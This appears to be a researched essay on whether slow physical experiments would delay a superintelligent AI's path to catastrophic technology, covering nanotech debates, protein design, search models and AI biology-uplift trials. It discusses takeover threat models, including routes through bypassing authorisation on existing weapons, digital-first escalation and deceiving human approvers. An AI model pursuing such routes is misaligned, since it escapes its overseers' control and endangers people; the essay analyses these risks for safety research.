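In the first round against thrombin, all 167 new designs failed. Every strand carried extra DNA at its ends so that the laboratory could copy it, and these ends stuck to the part that was supposed to bind thrombin. If the laboratory had tested ten times as many designs with the same flaw, nearly all of them would probably have failed too.

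The myoglobin agents had a different setback. In the second round they made more designs of a type that had seemed to work, but many of them also stuck to other proteins. The agents found the problem in the data without human help, used other shapes for most of the next batch, and recovered.

The parallel tests gave the agents a lot of information per round, but the agents still needed three rounds because each correction depended on a surprise in the previous results. That is still few compared with the 8 to 15 rounds of selection in the conventional method, which starts from trillions of random strands. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's performance, since the strongest thrombin binders that the researchers measured were modified versions of published sequences, and the ones designed from scratch bound much more weakly. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares would predict this pattern, in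 which better reasoning reduces the number of rounds.

### Does history show that new technology takes decades?

Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky from the same month, argues from the history of invention. Even very fast engineering projects have built on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but 36 years after researchers first made the type of molecule it uses. The Wright brothers needed four years to fly their first aeroplane, and by Sokolsky's count another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced aeroplanes. Submarines took 63 years to go from a working demonstration to sinking a warship.

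Sokolsky thinks developing self-copying nanomachines would be like developing the Wright brothers' aeroplane rather than the P-80 jet fighter. An AI would need people to run its experiments, so it would progress at roughly human speed. Sokolsky predicts that it would need human workers for at least 30 years.

The examples show why new technology shouldn't be judged by the fastest projects, but they are weak support for the 30-year figure. As one commenter replied, some of these inventions were delayed because few people were working on them or suitable materials didn't exist yet. The intervals include those delays as well as time spent thinking, raising money, finding customers and running tests, and an AI could shorten some of these much more than others. Another commenter agreed with Sokolsky that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but expected it to be significantly faster than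 human researchers if people cooperated.

Another argument is that an AI could pick whichever technology needs the fewest tests, and that a better planner might find shorter routes than the ones people took. This is a fair point against Sokolsky's figure, but it also suggests that the AI wouldn't choose nanotechnology. It might start from living cells, which already copy themselves. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that the cells would have to communicate with one another and with the AI, which would itself take a large research project. The post also says there are probably "vastly easier ways to kill all humans" than nanobots, though these would leave the AI with nobody to maintain its hardware. If that is right, slow progress in nanotechnology offers little protection against an AI that doesn't need to survive, or one that plans to keep human workers.

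### What did AlphaFold show?

A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Predicting a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids was an unsolved problem for decades. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

Yudkowsky thinks AlphaFold 2's success should embarrass his critics. In his reply to *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, he recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence probably couldn't solve protein folding. He considered it the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and argued only that an AI could solve it for proteins chosen to be especially predictable. AlphaFold 2, a program far short of superintelligence, later solved it for natural proteins in general. He says the reasoning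 in the post would have led its author to declare AlphaFold 2 impossible.

The difficulty of exact calculation turned out to be a poor argument against predicting protein structures by computer. AlphaFold 2 uses regularities that make most of the calculation unnecessary, so it doesn't have to solve the quantum equations for a protein. Other fields may contain similar regularities that nobody has found.

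But AlphaFold 2 learned those regularities from experiments. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had contributed to since 1971. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he describes the method as "brute statistical force on deep patterns in an existing database". The program replaced a huge number of future experiments by learning from past ones, but nobody has a comparable archive of nanomachines.

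Sokolsky also listed things that AlphaFold 2 couldn't do, such as predict how a protein changes shape under different conditions or how it fits together with other molecules. Newer programs can partly do the second. Yudkowsky's stronger remaining argument is that a designer can discard every idea whose behaviour is uncertain, whereas a predictor has to deal with whatever proteins nature has produced.

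### How many designs must a laboratory test?

A common task in protein design is to make a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. With older, physics-based methods, generally fewer than 1% of designs worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. *De novo protein design*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers almost always had to follow up the computer's initial designs with large-scale laboratory screening.

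AI models have changed this within a few years. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) reports success rates of 10 to 100% for the program BindCraft, depending on the target. *SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports 70 to 80% on two medically relevant targets.

In *BoltzGen*, Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested their program on nine harder targets, all unlike any protein whose structure scientists had measured with something bound to it. The program generated 60,000 designs for each target. A laboratory tested 15 designs per target and found strong binders for six of the nine targets.

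A higher success rate can turn a long search into a single round. If each design has an independent 0.01% chance of working, a batch of 15 has about a 0.15% chance of containing a success. At 1% per design the chance is 14%, and at 10% it is 79%. Real failures aren't independent, however. In the BoltzGen test, three of the nine targets yielded no strong binder. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports a similar result from outside users, who designed peptides (short protein chains) with BindCraft and got good binders for some targets but no detectable binding for another.

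Designs also succeed less often as the task becomes more demanding. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* notes that proteins designed to perform a function tend to succeed less often than simple spiral-shaped ones. Stark and colleagues designed 1,808 peptides to disable a protein that bacteria need, and 352 of them (19.5%) strongly slowed the bacteria's growth. The researchers then altered the parts of each peptide that were meant to grip the target, a change that should stop a peptide working if it works as intended. This happened for only 54 peptides, or 3% of the original designs. A self-copying machine would have to do far more than bind to a target. Even for a drug, Stark and colleagues caution that strong binding is only the first step, because it doesn't show whether the molecule will reach its target in the body, remain stable or have the desired effect.

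The aptamer experiment also aimed to make a molecule that sticks to a protein, but there was less data to learn from, and computation was much less able to replace the laboratory. Cutts and colleagues checked whether 12 computational measures could have picked out the successful myoglobin designs in the third round without a laboratory. Ten did about as well as guessing, or worse. The two useful ones measured only how stably the DNA would fold and took no account of the target. Cutts and colleagues attribute the poor performance of such models to the small number of measured DNA structures.

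AI would have even less data on new kinds of nanomachines than it has on aptamers. Current evidence suggests that AI can greatly reduce the number of rounds of experiments when people have already measured many similar things, but it has not yet shown that it can do so elsewhere. A superintelligence might be able to infer more from sparse data than today's programs can. It could also gather the missing measurements first, but that would itself require rounds of physical experiments.

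### What would a proper estimate look like?

The argument between Yudkowsky and Sokolsky is hard to settle because neither gives a detailed estimate of the work involved. Epoch AI finds that such estimates are missing across the whole subject. To produce them, it proposes that researchers define a technology, specify the AI workforce and estimate how long the work would take. The technology might be a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onwards. The workforce might be AIs that can each replace a human remote worker and run on one high-end chip. Researchers would then vary the assumptions to see how the time estimate changes.

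Epoch AI defends the idea with cases in which people worked out a technology long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and showed that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. The examples are also weaker evidence that calculation can replace development than that it can show what is possible, because engineers did a great deal of testing between Tsiolkovsky's equation and the first rocket in space.

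Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that a weaker system can still provide an upper bound on the time needed. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the estimate were many decades instead, people who expect a fast takeover would have to say which abilities beyond those of human experts would speed up the work.

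Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of how quickly an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power. That study is about scaling up a technology engineers already understand. An estimate for nanotechnology would have to start with a list of the unmeasured facts, the test that would establish each one, and which tests depend on the results of others. Neither Yudkowsky's scenario nor Sokolsky's 30-year figure includes such a list.

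## How much faster can a smarter system go when each test takes a fixed time?

When one part of a job speeds up and the rest doesn't, the slow part limits the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Then:

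speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole project approaches 1/(1 − *f*) as *s* grows without limit. For example, if thinking takes 80 days of a 100-day project, infinitely fast thought still leaves 20 days of other work, so the project can become at most five times as fast.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives a less favourable example, in which writing a design takes only 20% of the total time. An AI that writes designs 20 times as fast would make the whole job 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one would make it only 1.25 times as fast. The 20% is an assumption, and an AI that also sped up the checking would speed up the whole job more.

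Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of testing. A smarter system might need fewer tests because it chooses them better, and a model of this effect has to describe how the system chooses.

### A model of choosing what to test

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built such a model. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, such as possible changes to a design, and a fraction *r* of them are productive, meaning that they would improve the result. The agent picks one, tests it and moves on to the next. Its intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it spots the best productive hypothesis and picks it. Otherwise it picks at random, and gets lucky with probability *r*. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis at each step is therefore:

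*π* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If every test takes equally long, the speed-up *M* from replacing a worse chooser with a better one is the ratio of their values of *π*.

Luuk sets *β* at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence. When one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligence succeeds with probability 0.91 and the ordinary researcher with probability 0.19, so *M* is about 4.8. When only one in a hundred is productive, the probabilities are 0.901 and 0.109, and *M* is about 8.3. As productive hypotheses become rarer, *M* approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If every hypothesis is productive, both succeed every time, so greater intelligence gives no advantage.

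### What happened in the simulations

Luuk then simulated searches with 100 real hypotheses each. The agent tests them one at a time and keeps those that raise a score. It can't test some until it has confirmed others, and a hypothesis's value may depend on which others the agent has already adopted. Most searches also include duds, which can never raise the score. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten important hypotheses also need approval, which makes their tests take 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one.

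The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, until the agent has made every improvement it can find.

| Scenario | Known at start | Duds per real hypothesis | Ordinary (*β* = 0.1) | Superintelligent (*β* = 0.9) | Perfect (*β* = 1) | Speed-up, 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
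| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approvals | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

A perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so the gap comes mostly from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. With fast digital tests, even an ordinary chooser finishes in 90 units, about a tenth of the time a perfect chooser needs with slow physical tests.

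The first two scenarios differ only in the duds. Adding them raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, nearly all of it because the ordinary researcher now wastes most tests on duds, while the superintelligence's own time hardly changes. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast catastrophe through new physical technology. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and a hard search in the physical domain means many slow tests for people and at least a few for the AI. The absolute time matters more than the ratio for judging how much warning there would be, because a ninefold speed-up would turn nine years of work into one year, or nine days into one day.

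Approvals cut the digital speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk says they slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, and proportionally they do, since the superintelligence takes 4.9 times as long as before and the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms the approvals delay the superintelligence less, by about 41 units compared with 56 for the ordinary researcher, and it still finishes well ahead. Amdahl's law applies again, because faster searching doesn't shorten the wait for an approval. The simulation assumes that the agent can't get around the approval, for example by deceiving the person who gives it.

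### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

A faster search is only one part of a catastrophe. Luuk lists six conditions, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has all the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it can get the rest quickly.
4. It can quickly turn its knowledge into control over something capable of causing a catastrophe.
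5. That knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses this ability to do so.

The second condition is a fork, and a system that already knows enough can skip the third. The chain leads to three routes:

- *Disaster waiting to happen.* A dangerous weapon or network already exists, and the AI knows enough to use it. Everything depends on how quickly it can get past the authorisation that protects the system. This is a mixed scenario with an existing actuator.
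- *Digital-first escalation.* The AI can find the missing knowledge through trials on computers, and can take control through computers too. This is a software-speed scenario.
- *Physical innovation.* The AI has to learn something through slow experiments. The third condition fails, so the catastrophe can't be fast, however intelligent the AI is. This is a physical-loop scenario.

Slow experiments therefore block only one of the three routes, as Luuk accepts. The six conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, since an AI could cause a catastrophe by accident, or over years, without meeting all of them.

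### How much of the ceiling is built in?

The ceiling of nine follows from the two values of *β*. Because *β* is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so no system can be more than ten times as fast as a researcher with a *β* of 0.1. If human researchers picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, the ceiling would be 1,000. The model includes no measurement of how often they do. Luuk also simulated an almost random chooser, with a *β* of 0.0009. The superintelligence was 77 times as fast as this chooser in the digital scenario and 82 times as fast in the physical one.

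In all six scenarios, an agent that chose tests perfectly was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as one with a *β* of 0.9. Luuk concludes that further intelligence would add little speed, but this result follows from the scale, which measures only how rarely the agent wastes a test. Even a perfect chooser has to confirm about nine hypotheses one after another, each taking the full test time, because the model includes no other way to learn.

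The system also has to make every available improvement before the timing ends, whereas an attacker would need only enough of them for one plan to work. Luuk notes that the lead of the system that chooses its tests better would look larger if fewer improvements were required, because that system makes its useful discoveries first.

Luuk calls the fixed length of each test "the model's strongest structural commitment". A real system might invent a quicker test or an instrument that lets researchers observe directly what they previously had to infer. A new method is itself a hypothesis and needs slow tests of its own, but the developer runs those only once and saves time on every later test. For example, a project with twenty rounds of twenty-day tests spends 400 days on testing. If the team first spent three such rounds developing a method that took two days per test, it would finish all the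 testing in 60 + 40 = 100 days. Luuk agrees that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

The simulation also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Luuk argues that such knowledge still needs confirmation, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But an engineer can act on a well-supported prediction before anyone has confirmed it, and accept the risk that it's wrong. Luuk also argues that Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked the knowledge that later generations built up. Some of that knowledge was experimental, such as precise observations of the planets. But people developed algebraic notation and calculus by thinking, and a fast enough thinker might have developed them alone.

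### What can a well-designed test save?

Each simulated test gives a yes or no answer about a single hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number needed by only a constant factor, which the ceiling already covers. That claim isn't true in general, because one test can sometimes rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the load at which a new kind of cable snaps, and there are a million possible values. Working up from the lightest load could take 999,999 tests. Starting in the middle instead eliminates half of the values with the first test, and each later test can halve the remainder. Twenty tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billion values would take 30 tests instead of up to a billion, so the saving grows with the size of the problem.

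Testing several cables at once reduces the number of rounds further. Three tests divide the range into four parts, and 999 tests divide it into a thousand. With *N* possible values and *p* tests per round, the search takes log *N* / log(*p* + 1) rounds, rounded up. Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, showed that no method can guarantee a quicker result. If each round takes 20 days, the figures for a million values are:

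| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 400 days |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 200 days |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 40 days |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 days |

Running 999 tests in parallel each round, instead of one, makes the search ten times as fast but uses about 100 times as many cables. An AI with a large automated laboratory could do this, but one with secret access to a single small laboratory might not be able to.

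Suppose that one key out of a million opens a lock, and that all the keys look equally promising. Each failed test rules out only one key, so no order of testing is better than any other, and a superintelligence would need as many tests on average as a child, about 500,000. Extra equipment shortens the search proportionally. With 999 identical locks, the longest possible search falls from 999,999 rounds to 1,001. Intelligence helps only if something about the keys makes some of them more likely to fit, which is the kind of advantage that *β* represents.

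How much a smarter system gains depends on the problem. It can save many tests when testing one candidate gives information about many others, but it saves none when each test rules out only one candidate and all the candidates look equally promising.

### When more researchers can't help

In other projects, nobody can set up the next test until the previous result is in. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes in parallel, but somebody would have to develop it first.

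A smarter system also can't avoid the wait by running every possible test at once. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. A million AI systems doing research would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, and copies of the same system tend to share the same biases.

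AI research can run into a fixed delay even though most of its experiments run on computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which better AI does better research, which leads to better AI after a delay *τ*. *R* is the strength of this feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements build on themselves only if *R* is above 1. However much research effort goes into the loop, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most *R* in each delay, which is a maximum growth rate of (ln *R*)/*τ*. If *R* is 2, the effect can grow by a factor of at most 16 in a year with a three-month delay, or 4,096 with a one-month delay. Both examples assume that *R* stays constant, but Burtsev expects it to fall as a line of research runs out of easy improvements.

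The evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments in AI research is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far researchers' work can substitute for the computing power that experiments use. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), their baseline estimate suggests that it can substitute well enough for AI progress to keep accelerating through software alone. Their other estimate, which accounts for the growing size of leading training runs, suggests that more thinking is of little use without more computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise expects even superhumanly fast digital researchers to spend time waiting for increasingly large experiments, though less than they would for physical ones.

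### How much does better choice save in practice?

Some laboratories already let software choose their experiments and machines carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published measurements of how much this helps in materials science and chemistry. The software typically needed a sixth as many experiments as the comparison method to reach the same result, and the reported gains ranged from 1.3 times to 100 times. The gains tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust, and they shrank when a laboratory was going to run a large share of the possible experiments anyway, since their order then hardly matters.

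However, the competing method was usually random choice, so the typical figure overstates the software's advantage over a skilled scientist. In one comparison, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software needed ten. In another, 50 chemists were ahead of the software for the first five experiments but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. Most of the measurements also come from replaying old data rather than new experiments. The methods tested were fairly simple statistical ones, so the results show that choosing tests better can save a lot of them, but not how many a superintelligence could save.

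Today's general-purpose AI models could probably get better at choosing informative experiments. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a series of results from published biology studies and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but by a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, their probabilities were no better than answering 50% every time. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to give accurate probabilities. When it chose which experiment to look at next, it got about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best of the leading models. On a field of biology left out of its training, a version of this model kept only 26% to 70% of its forecasting performance, depending on the field.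 Its confidence was still about right, but it was worse at telling which hypotheses were likelier.

A 2026 project also shows that laboratory work, rather than the reaction being tested, may account for much of the time a round of tests takes. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), an AI model chose recipes for making a protein, and an automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. Each test ran for about 20 hours, so doing them one at a time would have taken about 82 years. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the six rounds took six months, or about a month per round, although the reaction takes less than a day. The laboratory had to work through hundreds of plates of samples, and between rounds its staff bought new ingredients and improved the procedure. A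 better-organised laboratory might have cut much of that month without any improvement in the AI's choices.

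## What have laboratory trials shown about turning AI knowledge into working biology?

An AI can write a laboratory procedure in seconds, but somebody has to carry it out. Bacteria can contaminate the cells, or a few drops can go into the wrong tube, and an experienced biologist often notices problems that the written instructions don't mention. If this tacit knowledge takes years to acquire, lacking it would hold back anybody who has expert advice but no practice, including people working for a misaligned AI.

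Written tests can't measure that barrier. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Righetti and others then tested whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off.

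The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to work out which procedures to follow and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The tasks used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the paper.

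| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the result is very weak evidence about whether AI helps. It is compatible with AI users finishing anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often.

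The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, 21 had a higher completion rate in the AI group.

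The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. That average treats people who never succeeded as if they had finished on the last day of the trial, so it reflects both how quickly people succeeded and how many did. The AI group also needed fewer attempts, but the advice does not seem to have made each attempt shorter.

A few capable participants probably did well at all the core tasks. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, multiplying the rates in the table would give expected completion rates of about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group. The actual rates were several times higher. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but that rule explains only part of the gap.

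### What did forecasters expect?

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

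When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues also overestimated the success rates, assuming 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They recruited enough people to detect a difference that large, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that many experts expected, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

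The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half didn't change their estimate. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Evidently they thought beginners' lack of laboratory skill helps prevent an outbreak but isn't the main barrier.

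### Why did AI help so much more on computers?

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a similar comparison without a laboratory. They gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on computers, some of which took up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI, mostly models from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and weren't allowed to use AI.

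The scores are less impressive than the multiple. According to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the AI users still got most answers wrong. Those rounded scores differ by a factor of 3.4. The reported multiple is larger, presumably because it comes from a statistical model. A low starting point also leaves more room for a large multiple. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells, so even perfect advice could have raised that rate by a factor of only about 1.8.

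The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may improve digital analysis substantially more than physical laboratory work. The obvious explanation, tacit knowledge, only partly fits the details of the trial. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to find it very hard. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves in a few weeks, with a lot of help from YouTube, which both groups rated as their most useful resource. Relative to the internet group, the AI group did worst at assembling DNA, a task that starts with a problem that can be solved at a desk.

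Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) studied that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, and then the right method for joining them. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the correct pieces. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

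But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The AI models had often given participants wrong advice. Only those 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, which is a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% for all 56. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have produced the DNA. That figure is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

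Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, but they made that forecast before the reanalysis appeared.

Some of the difficulty was also in how people used the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of their cells. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. From week two to week eight, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in computer-based tasks, where AI models working alone often outscored beginners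 using AI.

The contrast between the studies shows that high scores on biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory results for beginners. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of laboratory practice, because wrong advice and poor questions also contributed, and the participants and tasks differed between studies. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and such trials are slow to organise. Active Site's cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to Righetti, and AI companies released four new leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory.

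### Does AI help experienced biologists?

Beginners far outnumber experienced biologists, but experts with AI could probably reach a dangerous level of ability earlier because they can recognise bad advice, ask better questions and do the laboratory work. Righetti says trials with experts will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. There appears to be no published randomised trial of AI's effect on experts' laboratory work.

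AI companies test how well biologists plan with AI. *Section 2*, a summary of the tests Anthropic reported in 2026 for its Mythos Preview model, describes a trial in which people used AI to write a plan for a difficult virology task. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure. In a separate trial about catastrophic biological attacks, the assessors found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

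These trials suggest that newer models leave fewer errors for a user to discover in the laboratory. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 may mean fewer rounds of correction, but it doesn't mean that a third of the plans became workable, because one critical failure is enough to ruin an experiment. The number of rounds saved depends on whether the biologist would notice the remaining failures while working, which a written test can't measure.

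The general public gets less help than the participants in some of these studies did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk biology tasks. This is some reassurance about misuse by outsiders, but less about a misaligned system, which wouldn't need to ask a restricted version of itself for the information.

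In everyday research, too, scientists use AI a lot but seem to get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall reports on in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### What happened when AI directed the experiments?

In the trials with beginners, people decided what to do and the AI answered their questions. OpenAI reversed these roles in a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. Its GPT-5 model suggested changes to a laboratory procedure, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and GPT-5 suggested further changes. The team repeated this cycle several times (Axios, *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, 2025).

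OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports a 79-fold improvement in the efficiency of a routine DNA procedure. That is a striking gain from a model that couldn't do any of the physical work, but it doesn't mean the work became 79 times as fast. A more efficient procedure can save time indirectly, if a step that used to fail now works the first time. The scientists had manual skill that the trial's beginners lacked, so the project can't show how much an AI could achieve through unskilled helpers.

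In the 2026 protein-making project described earlier, robots at Ginkgo Bioworks replaced most of the scientists' manual work. GPT-5's best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes in all, several thousand fewer than OpenAI announced.

People still did a good deal:

- They prepared the ingredients, loaded them into the machines and took them out again.
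- When GPT-5 noted in the first round that identical samples were giving very different results, staff reformulated some of the ingredients and tested them by hand. The typical variation then fell to 17%, from over 40% on some plates.
- They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for. Most of the enzymes it suggested weren't on sale, so it had to do without them.
- Halfway through, they improved the DNA and the cell extract that every recipe used.

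It is hard to say how much of the last gain came from GPT-5, because in the same round the researchers also gave the model internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Any of these changes could have contributed to the sharp improvement in costs and yields, and the project had no comparison group in which human scientists used the same robots.

The project shows that rounds can get shorter with practice. OpenAI says GPT-5 broke the record within three rounds and two months of getting the new tools. The whole project took six months, so the first three rounds must have taken about four months. The average length of a round therefore fell from roughly 40 days to 20, although the reaction itself got no faster.

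Laboratories with robots still need to choose good experiments, and current models are uneven at that. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the start-up Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

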